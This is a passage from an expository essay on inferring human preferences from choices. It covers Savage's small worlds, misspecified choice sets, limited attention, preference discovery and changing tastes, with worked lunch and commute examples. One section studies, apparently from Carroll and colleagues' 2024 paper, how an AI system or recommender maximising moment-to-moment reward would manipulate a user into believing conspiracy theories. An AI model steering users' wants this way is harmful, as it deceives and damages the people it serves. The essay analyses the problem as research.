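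A researcher can find such errors on a small map by comparing the approximate planner with an exact one, as Shah and colleagues did when they measured how much reward their neural network lost. This comparison isn't possible when the map is too large for exact planning.

### Savage's small worlds

More computing power, however much, can't determine which facts a program should include in the state. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), the statistician Leonard Savage discusses this problem for human decisions. He defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A person could in principle consider every possible state of the *grand world* and choose, once and for all, how to live, but Savage says people can't even plan a picnic that way. They make each decision in a *small world*, which ignores most of the distinctions between states. If the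 larger world is a dozen eggs, any of which may be rotten, then "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state in a small world that contains only that egg, but it covers 2,048 states of the dozen.

A small world simplifies outcomes as well. In one of Savage's examples, Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. Each of these outcomes is certain in the small world but a gamble in the grand world, because its value to Jones depends on what else happens. The convertible will be worth its fragility only if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he would rather have the cash if someone in his family fell ill. His preference for the convertible is sound only if he also prefers the corresponding gamble.

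The same test applies to the claim that a walker prefers the cafe. Suppose, as before, that the cafe is worth 14 and donuts 6, but that 14 is an average. The cafe is worth 20 when a friend is there, which is half the time, and 8 when the walker eats alone. Just before payday, the price of the meal lowers both cafe values by 5. After a doctor's warning about sugar, donuts are worth only 1.

| Circumstances | Cafe with friend | Cafe alone | Donuts |
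|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Just before payday | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| Just before payday, after the warning | 15 | 3 | 1 |

A walker who doesn't know whether the friend will come prefers the cafe in every row, so the simple preference is fairly accurate. It is wrong right before payday if the walker hasn't had the doctor's warning and knows that the friend is away. An assistant that had learned only "prefers the cafe" would book the wrong place on those days.

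When the observer is missing a fact, a change of plan can also look like giving in to temptation. Suppose the walker sets out for the cafe just before payday, gets a message at the fork that the friend isn't coming, and turns in at the donut shop. A naive discounter would take the same path, so an observer who can't see the message can't tell that this walker has learned something new.

Savage also proves that the utilities that fit someone's choices in a small world match those of the grand world, as long as the choices in the small world satisfy his postulates for rational preference. In the example, the average of 14 is the right utility for the cafe. The probabilities, however, may not match. Suppose the friend comes only on dry days, and the walker thinks that dry and wet days are equally likely. On an ordinary day, a voucher for the cafe if it is dry and donuts if it is wet is worth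 (20 + 6)/2 = 13 to the walker. An observer who values the cafe at 14 in all weather can explain a value of 13 only by concluding that the walker thinks a dry day is 87.5% likely. This is wrong because the voucher's extra value comes from the friend's company on dry days. The restaurant model could make the same kind of mistake, since it infers beliefs and utilities together.

Even the result about utilities assumes a person with consistent preferences over the whole grand world, which Savage calls an extreme idealisation. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, says that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world. Savage used those words to describe planning a whole life in every detail, but Binmore's reading is broadly fair, because Savage adds that people can apply the principle only by confining their attention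 to small worlds. He could not give rules for choosing these worlds, and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience. A program that infers preferences would need some substitute for that judgement.

### When a reward stands in for a missing fact

If the state leaves out something that affects behaviour, a flexible reward function can often compensate, and the model will still fit. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review research that infers preferences from journeys and daily schedules, and warn that the fitted reward can absorb beliefs and constraints the state omits. For example, a model might infer that someone likes staying at home when the person is looking after a child or has no transport they can use.

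Tran and his co-authors also give the example of a driver who avoids a toll road. The driver may dislike paying, have to reach a school by a deadline, have no suitable vehicle, not know about the road, or be avoiding congestion. There may even have been no detour, only a gap in the GPS record. They note that an unrestricted reward model can accommodate all six explanations.

These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen without the toll. Suppose the toll road saves time worth 1 unit of utility, and a driver takes the slower free road on four weekdays out of five because she drops a child at a school there. On the fifth day she takes the toll road, and she doesn't mind the toll. A softmax model with α = 1 that includes only time and the toll will infer that paying the toll lowers her utility by 2.39 units. It will then predict that without a toll she would use the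 faster road 73% of the time, when she would still use it only 20% of the time. The model fits the original frequencies perfectly, so more weeks of the same data would not reveal the mistake.

Adding the school run to the state would correct the error. For such a commute, Tran and colleagues include the time, the current activity, remaining commitments, available vehicles, money already spent and what the traveller knows about the network. They also note that the state may have to include habits and plans. Few records cover all of this. A household survey may record the school run but cover only a day or two, while GPS can track someone for much longer but provides little information about why they made each trip.

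### Not knowing how the world works

An observer with a complete list of facts would still need the transition function, the rule for how those facts change after each action. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that a driving simulator can supply it when the person being observed is parking a car. Nobody has such a simulator for the people in YouTube videos and history books, so the observer has to infer the transition function as well as the rewards.

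Knowing the true rules would not be enough either, because people act on the rules they believe in. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. If a program is built to assume that the person knows the drug never works, no value placed on the cure can explain taking it, so the program has to infer another reward, such as a side effect. But someone who falsely believes that the drug works half the time would take it if they valued the cure at more than twice the trouble of taking it.

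Economists often avoid this problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Without it, researchers would have to infer far too much from behaviour. With 1,600 states and four actions, a complete record of how often someone takes each action contains 4,800 independent numbers, while a full set of beliefs about where each action leads contains about 10 million.

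Beliefs are easier to infer when the observer already knows what the person wants. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. By assuming this and restricting the form the players' beliefs could take, the researchers could infer how the players thought serve direction affected their chances. Researchers can't use that approach to discover what someone wants.

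Savage has a general way to represent uncertainty about rules. Suppose a cook has a sixth egg that may be rotten and doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelette. Savage includes whether it would in the state, so there are four states instead of two. An observer could do the same for every rule the person might be unsure about, but each yes-or-no question doubles the number of states, which brings back the curse of dimensionality. The method also works only for questions somebody has thought to ask. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) uses "large world" for situations in which people don't know or anticipate everything that might be relevant, and considers learning methods that leave room for new concepts.

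### The coarse models people use

People choose lunch without considering millions of states. If the walker thinks only about hunger, price and which shops are open, an observer may need only those facts to explain the choice. On this view, the observer needs to model only the small world that the person used, not the grand world. Savage gives the idea some support when he says that everyone has a lot of experience in isolating decisions, and that people agree considerably about how to do it.

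Shafer (1986) raises a difficulty for this reply in *Savage Revisited*. He argues that people construct small worlds, and to some extent their preferences, when they analyse a decision. If so, the person may have had no definite small world in mind for the observer to recover, and describing the decision differently might have produced a different preference.

The reply is also stronger for prediction than for advice. A model that leaves out health may predict the lunches of someone who never thinks about health at lunchtime. But if that person would choose differently after being reminded of the doctor's warning, the model is a poor guide to what an assistant should recommend. One way to test whether a small world is adequate for advice is to tell people a fact it omits and see whether their preferences change.

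Researchers can test whether a model's small world includes enough for prediction by recording an omitted fact, such as whether the friend was at the cafe. If that fact helps to predict choices that the model treats as having been made in the same state, the small world leaves out too much.

Savage also gives a formal condition. Let f and g be the grand-world values of two outcomes, such as the cafe and the donuts, and let B be any event in the small world that the person thinks possible. The small world is adequate only if

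E(f − g | B) = E(f − g)

The average advantage of one outcome over the other must be the same whatever happens in the small world. The weather example fails this condition because the cafe's advantage over donuts is 14 on dry days and 2 on wet ones. Savage thinks there is little risk of being misled in practice, but he admits that he can't find a way to verify the condition without taking the idea of a grand world too seriously.

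He does give a case where the condition plainly holds. The numbers drawn in a lottery normally have no connection with anything else in a person's life, so they don't affect how much that person values a prize. Researchers could therefore draw lots to decide which roads to close or when to waive a toll. Tran and colleagues also distinguish between predicting further journeys of the same kind, which tests a model's forecasts, and predicting the response to an intervention, which is better evidence about the reward. Waiving the toll on randomly chosen days would soon have shown that the model was wrong about the driver with the school run, but the researchers would still have had to find out about the school.

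## Not knowing which options a person had

An observer who knows every relevant fact about a street may still not know which places a person could have gone to, or which ones the person thought of. For someone choosing lunch, the *feasible* options are the places they can afford and reach in time. The *known* options are the ones they have heard of and remember, and the *considered* options are the ones they compare. A person's *option set* contains the options that were both feasible and known when they chose. Economists call the part of this set that the person compares the *consideration set*.

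A choice reveals a preference only relative to the alternatives the person thought they had. If someone weighs a donut against a meal at the cafe and eats the donut, the choice shows that they preferred the donut that day, unless they made a mistake. But if they thought the donut shop was the only place in town, it shows only that they would rather have a donut than nothing.

Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer who wrongly assumes a person could take some action may infer that the person places a high value on not taking it. In one of their examples, a program monitors the keystrokes of someone who keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them. The person couldn't log in directly, but a program that assumes they could might infer that they intended to reset their passwords over and over.

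### A hundred lunches

Suppose that in 100 lunches a person picks donuts 60 times, the cafe 40 times and the noodle shop never. Under a softmax model with α = 1, these choices imply that donuts are worth 0.41 more than the cafe. If the noodle shop was an option every time, they also imply a strong dislike of noodles. Someone with a 3% chance of choosing noodles at each lunch would have less than a 5% chance of never choosing them in 100 lunches, so noodles are very probably worth at least 2.6 less than the cafe, and the data set no upper limit on the difference.

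If the person had never heard of the noodle shop, their recorded choices are equally likely whatever they think of noodles, so the observer has learned nothing about whether they like them. The inferred preference between donuts and the cafe stays the same, because softmax odds between two options don't depend on a third. But noodles could be the person's favourite. If noodles were worth 1 more than donuts, the person would choose them 62% of the time after hearing about the shop, but an assistant that had treated the shop as a rejected option would never have mentioned it.

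Observing more lunches doesn't show whether the person would like the noodle shop. Suppose the observer starts with a 50% probability that the person knows the shop and, independently, a 50% probability that they would like it as much as the cafe. Someone who doesn't know the shop, or likes it less than the cafe, would never go. The record almost rules out a person who knows the shop and likes it as much, which leaves a one-third probability that they would like it as much. If the observer had started with a 90% probability that the person knew the shop, that figure would be 9%. Both figures would be the same after a thousand lunches without noodles.

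The comparison between donuts and the cafe can also go wrong if the person doesn't think of the cafe every day. Suppose they always think of donuts, and eat donuts whenever the cafe doesn't occur to them. Each row below produces 60 donut lunches and 40 cafe lunches on average:

| Lunches at which they consider the cafe | How often they then choose it | Inferred value of the cafe minus donuts |
|---|---|---|
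| 100% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 80% | 1.39 |

The person in the last row strongly prefers the cafe, although they eat there less often. If nothing else changed, we could not tell these three people apart, however many of their lunches we observed.

The restaurant model handles only one unknown of this kind, which is whether a particular shop on the map is open. A walker who is sure the noodle shop is closed behaves much like one who has never heard of it, so the model could represent the second walker too. But the researchers have to specify in advance which shop might be closed, and the model can't represent options that aren't on the map, such as bringing lunch from home.

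A 10-by-10 grid has 48,620 shortest routes from corner to corner, and a planner in effect compares them all. On real roads, as Tran and colleagues explain, analysts don't observe which routes a traveller considered, and generating a list of plausible routes can bias the inference unless the method corrects for how the list was made. Models that treat a trip as a series of road-by-road choices don't need a list, but they assign some probability to every feasible route, and the driver may not know many of these routes.

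### When the observer has the wrong list

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a program is wrong about the options a person chose from. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack with more peanuts on the same shelf. A program that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

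They classify these errors by how the program's list differs from the person's, and by whether the best option on either list was open to the person. They leave out cases where the person picks something that isn't on the program's list, because the program can then detect that its list is wrong.

Their main experiments used four 20-by-20 grid worlds with lava and a goal. A simulated person picked the best path from a random list, and the program used a different list to infer how the person felt about lava and about time spent on the grid. The program then planned its own path with the inferred reward. *Regret* is the true reward it lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one, averaged here over 24 cases of each kind:

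| The program's list | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Omits some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Omits some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.23 |
| Omits some and adds others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so a wrong list often made no difference to the program's path. Negative regret means the program did better with the wrong list than it would have with the right one.

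Freedman and her co-authors also prove that the expected regret is zero under certain conditions. If the person would pick the same path from either list, any loss becomes an equal gain when the program's list and the person's list are swapped. These losses and gains cancel if both arrangements are equally likely. They are equally likely when the lists are drawn at random, but real errors are probably more common in one direction. A program working from a street map is more likely to include shops the person has never heard of than to omit ones they know.

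The worst errors happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the program's list. In one case, the person had only two paths, both poor, and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other path on the program's list was shorter and crossed less lava, so the program inferred that the person wanted long walks through lava. Regret in this class reached 24.7. If the program's list includes everything the person could do, it normally also includes something worse than what they chose, which limits the error. The peanut shopper is an exception because they had noticed only one pack.

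A single option that the person never considered can be enough to cause harm. In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, all of which went through lava. The program's list included one more path, which avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The program assumed the person had rejected this path, and the program's regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that programs should err towards long lists of options, which make the worst class of error less likely. This seems sensible for a program that can't detect which error it is making. But the mistakes about peanuts and noodles both come from lists that are too long, so the program would also need a way to check whether the person knew about the options listed.

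### Separating attention from preference in market data

Economists have worked on this problem for decades. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), Charles Manski proposed a general model in 1977 in which people draw their choice sets from a distribution the researcher doesn't know. The probability of choosing x is then

P(x) = Σ P(S) × P(x | S)

where S is a set of options, P(S) is the probability that the person chooses from that set, and the sum runs over all possible sets. A record of choices gives only the total on the left. To separate attention, P(S), from preference, P(x | S), a researcher needs more data or more assumptions.

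Researchers can ask people what they considered or track their eyes, but Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose*, caution that many such methods measure what goes into attention and not consideration itself. They also describe theoretical work, including a 2012 paper by Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, on using changes in the available options to infer what people considered and preferred. A simple version assumes that removing an option the person hadn't noticed doesn't affect which others they notice. Under that assumption, if someone who always eats donuts switches to the cafe when the noodle shop closes, they must have considered noodles and liked donuts better. In general, the 2012 model only narrows down the possible preferences. Another model in this literature identifies them fully, but only if the researcher sees choices from every possible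 menu, which for ten shops means about a thousand menus.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use price changes instead. If people compare all their options, raising the price of their usual choice by $100 has the same effect on switching as cutting the price of every alternative by $100. The two effects differ if people ignore the alternatives until something is wrong with their usual choice.

For example, suppose the person who considers the cafe at half of their lunches faces a price change worth 0.5 units of utility. A model that assumes they always compare both places predicts that the cafe's share will rise from 40% to 52%, whether the cafe gets cheaper or donuts get more expensive. But a cheaper cafe has no effect on days when they don't think of it, so its share rises only to 43%. More expensive donuts might also prompt them to consider the cafe more often. If they now consider it at 70% of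 lunches, its share rises to 61%. The gap between 43% and 61% is evidence about attention. If more expensive donuts didn't make them consider the cafe more often, both changes would raise its share to 43%, and this evidence would be missing.

The proofs cover two main kinds of model and combinations of them. In the first, people either stick with a default without looking at the alternatives or compare all the options. In the second, each option has an independent chance of being considered, based on its features. The researcher doesn't need a variable that affects attention but not preference, which earlier methods usually required. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the approach in a laboratory, where participants chose from subsets of ten goods. It accurately recovered how often each good had been available and what the participants preferred from their choices alone.

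They then applied it to Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance programme, where more than 90% of people tend to stay in the same plan. Moving people to a cheaper plan might help if they stay because they haven't looked at the alternatives, but not if they stay because switching is a burden to them, since they will then move back. Allowing for inattention, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimate that moving everyone to cheaper plans would bring negligible benefits on average, but that moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large ones.

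Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume much less about attention, and learn less as a result. They assume only that each person chooses from at least some minimum number of options. For example, if a person considers at least two of three restaurants, one donut lunch shows only that donuts aren't their least favourite option.

Barseghyan and colleagues applied this to 111,890 American households choosing a car insurance deductible, the amount a household pays itself after an accident. The company offered five deductibles, and they assumed that each household considered at least three. About 15% chose $200, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. This is odd because going from $250 to $200 raised the premium by as much as going from $200 to $100. A household willing to pay that amount to save $50 after an accident should be glad to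 pay it again to save another $100. The choice makes sense if the household never considered the $100 deductible, perhaps because the sales agent didn't quote it. Assuming also that the number of options a household considers doesn't depend on its risk aversion, they find that at least 76% of households must have considered fewer than all five.

That figure depends on a model in which households make no errors when comparing the options they consider. If a household looked at all five and picked $200 because it seemed a reasonable compromise, the model would count it as having a limited choice set.

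Estimates of risk aversion depend heavily on the assumptions about attention. To avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000, the average household would pay between $62 and $307 more than the expected loss. Two models that specified exactly how households form their choice sets gave much narrower ranges, $115 to $117 and $211 to $216. These ranges don't overlap, so their precision comes largely from the assumptions. The data rejected the model with the lower range.

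Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2019), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, show that stronger assumptions can give a single answer. One is that people's ranking of any two options switches only once as risk aversion increases. Another is that something affecting the options' value, such as the base price of insurance, varies independently of people's preferences. In data on car and home insurance, they find that households are strongly risk averse on average but consider low coverage more often than high coverage. A model that assumes households consider every option could therefore underestimate their risk aversion.

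Researchers studying these insurance markets start with a list of the feasible options, observe prices and have records of many buyers. They could not count on having any of this information for a decision like emigrating.

### Inferring what a driver overlooks

People can also know about an option but overlook something that affects its value, such as ice on the road. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) try to infer such oversights from behaviour. Their simulated drivers cross a grid with parked cars, traffic cones and ice, where a car slips sideways 40% of the time. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip.

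Each driver first chooses which objects to notice. Noticing more objects can lead to a better plan, but each one carries a mental penalty of 1. Drivers also have biases towards noticing or ignoring each kind of object. They then plan as if the objects they ignored weren't there, so a driver who tends to ignore ice may drive over it and slide into a parked car.

The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases and recorded 125 trips by each. Their program recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but was less accurate about parked cars. Overlooking a parked car can be so harmful that the benefit of noticing it outweighs most biases, which then have little effect on behaviour.

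For comparison, they fitted standard IRL to 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice. The model could include a reward for driving on ice and adjust the driver's noise and discount rate, but even the best fit was poor. The driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted model mostly avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A reward that could take a different value on every square might have fitted better, but it would have explained the driver's oversight as a preference for certain squares.

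Banerjee and colleagues also tested the method on ten traffic scenes from a dataset recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. The surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths, while a neural network drove the remaining car and could see only one of them at a time. The program reliably recovered biases about which vehicles to watch from 80 simulated trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving.

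The traffic was real, but the drivers whose biases the program inferred were simulated. The researchers also gave the program the true reward. They left testing on human behaviour, and inferring rewards and attention together, to future work. Inferring both will be harder, because someone who drives over ice may not have noticed it or may not mind the risk.

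## Preferences that change

A person who notices every option may still choose differently from one day to the next. The agent in the three restaurant walks ate donuts, then went to the cafe, then ate donuts again. Evans and colleagues gave this agent a single set of utilities for all three walks, so their program could attribute the differences to discounting, beliefs or noise, but not to a change in what the agent wanted.

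Leaving aside a taste for variety, at least four different things could produce these lunches:

| Explanation | How it produces donuts, cafe, donuts | What would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic inconsistency | The person always likes the cafe best, but gives in when there is no way around the donut shop | Repeat the three maps in a different order and see whether the choices follow the maps |
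| Learning facts | The person hears about the cafe after the first lunch, then discovers that lunch there takes an hour | Tell them both facts before the first lunch |
| Discovering tastes | The person knows donuts, tries the cafe and doesn't enjoy it | Give them a meal from the cafe before the first lunch |
| A change in wants | The person becomes keen on healthy food after the first lunch and loses interest after the second | Use one map and a person who already knows both places well |

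Dynamic inconsistency is easy to confuse with a change in preferences, because in both cases a person can abandon a plan without having learned anything new. Having the person order lunch a week ahead would help tell them apart. A hyperbolic discounter who has just eaten donuts would still order from the cafe for next Monday, then want donuts when Monday came. Someone who had stopped wanting the cafe's food would order donuts for Monday.

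The order of the lunches also matters. Suppose the person starts out preferring donuts, chooses their favourite 95% of the time, and has a 5% chance of switching favourites between one lunch and the next. If they choose donuts, then the cafe, then donuts again, two switches could explain the sequence, but a constant preference for donuts with one random error is 19 times as probable. If the cafe lunch had come last, a single switch would be about as probable as an error.

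Over a longer record, fixed utilities can hide a change completely. If the same person preferred donuts for 50 lunches and the cafe for the next 50, they would eat at each about half the time. A softmax model with fixed utilities would infer that they liked the two equally and predict even odds for the next lunch, even though they would choose the cafe 95% of the time. Letting the utilities change once would fix this. But if the utilities could change before every lunch, the model could fit any record, and each choice would be evidence only of what the person wanted that day.

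### Stable tastes and growing skills

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argue that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. Changed tastes can explain any behaviour after the fact, so they recommend looking for changes in prices, incomes or skills instead.

Stigler and Becker explain how behavior can change while tastes stay the same. In their account, people ultimately want basic things, such as the enjoyment of music, which they produce from time, skill and goods such as concert tickets. Someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at appreciating it, so an hour of listening gives them more enjoyment than it used to. They then listen more, although their taste for enjoyment hasn't changed. Stigler and Becker treat addiction, custom, advertising and fashion in similar ways.

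The same account could explain why someone comes to like the cafe. Suppose donuts are worth 6, and a cafe meal is worth 4 for the first ten visits and 8 after that, once the person has learned to appreciate the food. Compared with eating donuts, someone who foresees this loses 20 over the first ten visits and gains 2 on each later one, so they should start going if they expect to eat more than 20 lunches. Someone whose preferences will simply change has no such reason to put up with the early meals. The theory therefore makes predictions that an observer could test.

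This account requires the observer to infer a skill that nobody can see. If the person moves from donuts to the cafe without any sign of planning for it, a growing skill and a changing taste may explain the move equally well. The stable preference is also for something as general as enjoyment, which doesn't appear on the map. An observer who knew that the person had always wanted enjoyment would still need to know which lunch provided it.

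### People who are still finding out what they like

A person can also have stable tastes without knowing what they are. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018) give the example of a coauthor who thought she would dislike celeriac until she tried it. They distinguish this from learning facts about the world. In their model, a person starts with a guess about how much she will like each good. Once she consumes a minimum amount, or "nibble", she learns how much she actually likes it and never forgets. She also plans ahead, so she may try something that looks worse than her usual choice in case it turns out to be better.

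Even so, some goods aren't worth trying. Suppose she knows that donuts are worth 6 to her, and thinks the cafe has a one in four chance of being worth 8 and is otherwise worth nothing. On average, she gets 4 less from trying the cafe than from eating donuts, and what she learns gains her only 0.5 at each later lunch. Without discounting, she should try it only if she has more than eight lunches left after that one. If she has six, she will eat donuts every day, even if the cafe would have been her favourite.

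Delaney and colleagues prove that choices in their model eventually become stable, but don't necessarily match the person's true preferences. People are less likely to learn their true preferences if they are impatient, averse to risk, poor or short of time, or if the goods are expensive, rare or available only in large amounts. Delaney and colleagues also expect people to become too pessimistic about untried goods, because people will probably try a good they overestimate and discover their mistake, but may never try one they underestimate.

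They tested this online with 646 people, who spent a budget on invented fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit was worth a fixed number of points, which the researchers later converted into money. Subjects saw only a rough estimate of a fruit's value until they bought one unit, and then the software showed them the true value. They could always buy bread instead, which they knew was worth 65 points.

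| At the end of the experiment | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects who had tried every fruit | 16% | 50% |
| Subjects who had tried every fruit better than bread | 26% | 58% |
| Average error in the values they believed | −2.9 points | −2.0 points |
| Share of the best possible score in the final round | 90.7% | 95.4% |

In the 20-round version, 97% of subjects tried nothing new in the final round. About a third had tried every fruit they guessed was better than bread, but had missed at least one that actually was. An observer who took these subjects' settled choices as their true preferences would have been wrong.

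Subjects also lost points for reasons other than undiscovered tastes. In 21% of choices, they bought something they had already tried when an option they knew to be better was available. The experiment also made learning much easier than usual, since software showed subjects each exact value after one purchase. Because the researchers assigned the values as points, the experiment is evidence about how much people explore, not about whether their real tastes are stable.

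Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner's true reward stays fixed, and show that what an observer can recover depends on how the learner improves. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall shrinks to zero, they can identify the best action and little else. For example, someone who always eats at the cafe does as well as possible whether the cafe is the only good place in town or every place is equally good.

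The observer can infer more if the learner's choices settle into a softmax pattern based on increasingly accurate estimates of the rewards. The observer can then count how often the learner takes each action and convert the frequencies into rewards. Early mistakes distort the counts but matter less over time. Suppose the cafe is worth 2 more than donuts and α = 1, but the person chooses at random for the first 20 lunches and follows the softmax pattern after that. If the person chose each option exactly as often as expected, the observer would infer a difference of 0.80 after 40 lunches, 1.68 after 200 and 1.96 after 2,000.

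This guarantee requires the learner's estimates to approach the truth for every action. Delaney and colleagues' agent may not meet this condition, because she may stop experimenting while still wrong about the cafe. The observer must also know α, and the reward must stay the same, because otherwise the counts would mix old preferences with new ones. The results are theoretical, and Abdel Sadek and his co-authors acknowledge that softmax choice doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning.

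### When an assistant can change what someone wants

Even if an observer could solve all these problems and knew exactly what a person wanted at every moment, an assistant would still have to decide which of those wants to serve, and its own actions might change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with an MDP extended to include a *cognitive state*, θ, which covers anything about the person that affects how they evaluate an action. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the transition function gives the probabilities of both the next θ and the next state of the world.

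In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob values being left alone at 10 and being shown a theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who values being shown another at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original views. If each step is scored by what Bob wants at that moment, leaving him alone for three steps earns 30, while showing him a theory every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises this total will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

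Carroll and his co-authors argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar objective, because each click reflects what the user wants when clicking. They compare this objective with seven others:

| Objective | Whose wants count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
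| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old wants or leave the person unhappy later |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their wants, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
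| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Makes the system less capable, and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One chosen set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Serving someone's initial wants can harm them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the ambition, above all others, to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial wants will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

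ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight objectives. It permits a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. It then picks a permitted policy that can't be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. This protects Bob, because his original self would object to the conspiracy theories. But Carroll and colleagues describe another case with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want a nudge now, but she will be glad of it once she is energised. ParetoUD rules out this nudge too. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the numbers can do both.

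These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would in practice. Carroll and colleagues also say that readers may disagree with their judgements about which outcomes are bad. Their definition of influence needs a baseline in which the system does nothing, which is hard to specify for a recommender that must always show something. They also don't think every change in what someone asks for is a change in that person's reward function. A person who has just had breakfast doesn't want another, and someone who corrects a false belief may want something different. Carroll and colleagues would generally not count either as a change in reward, but current methods for learning rewards don't cleanly separate such cases from changes in reward.

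Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than to satisfy preferences. This avoids having to pick one of Diana's reward functions, but leaves open whether a good assistant would nudge her.

### Choosing for a later self

People face a similar problem when they make decisions that will change them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that an experience such as having a first child can transform people in two ways. It teaches them what the experience is like for them, which they could not have known beforehand, and it can change what they care about most. Choosing by expected utility requires a value for each outcome. If the value of being a parent depends on what it will be like, Paul argues, people without children can't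 assign it, so they can't make the choice rationally in this way. They might instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

One objection is that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. They can ask parents who resemble them, or look at studies of how parents fare, and assign probabilities to how good or bad parenthood would be for them. Paul replies that relying on this evidence in place of one's own perspective would be an alienated way to make a personal choice. This reply seems weaker if the evidence only supplements that perspective. But even good evidence about how parents feel doesn't settle whether to judge parenthood by the values a person has now or by those they would have afterwards.

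An observer who tries to infer values from such choices has the same difficulty. Someone's decision to have a child reveals at most what they expected of parenthood. Delaney and colleagues expect preferences to be especially hard to discover for choices like houses, jobs and life partners, which people can't sample in small amounts. In their model's terms, the smallest possible nibble of parenthood is also very large.

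Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Here is how it might work for someone deciding whether to emigrate, with invented numbers. The future self in each column is the one who would exist after that choice:

| | Weight | Emigrate | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past self | 0.2 | 2 | 6 |
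| Present self | 0.3 | 4 | 5 |
| Future self | 0.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Weighted total | | 5.6 | 5.2 |

The present self would rather stay, but the average is higher for emigrating. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the average would be higher for staying, by 5.4 to 4.4. So the answer depends on the weights, and no record of the person's choices is likely to reveal what those weights should be.

The proposal also requires all the selves to measure utility on the same scale. If the 8 in the table should be a 6, the total for emigrating falls to 4.6 and the person should stay. Pettigrew recognises that he needs such comparisons, but we can't get them from softmax choices, which don't determine the scale of the rewards. If someone chooses more consistently after emigrating, they may care more about their options or just make fewer mistakes.

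Weighted averages don't remove the incentive to influence people either. If an assistant gives 40% of the weight to what Bob wanted at the start and 60% to what he wants at each moment, its best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist once it expects to deal with him for more than 12 steps. With equal weights, this is never the best policy.

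## Values that attach to how an outcome is reached

A person whose wants never change may still eat somewhere new each day, because they like variety. The restaurant model has no way to express this, or the liking for long walks that people suggested as a reason for Beth's detour. What a person values can depend on more or less of what happens along the way:

- *Terminal value* depends only on where the episode ends. The cafe is worth 14, however the walker got there.
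- *State-based value* depends on the present state and action. Each step of the walk might be worth 0.5. Researchers call a reward of this kind a *Markov reward*.
- *History-based value* depends on what happened earlier. The cafe might be worth 14 on most days, but only 5 if the walker ate there yesterday.

The formula that Evans and colleagues use can represent state-based value, since U(s, a) can include a reward for any step. On the earlier map, the direct road to the cafe took 6 steps and the detour took 8. If the cafe is worth 14 and there is no discounting, a terminal reward alone makes the two routes equally good. Adding 0.5 per step makes the direct road worth 17 and the detour 18, which explains why someone who likes walking would take the detour.

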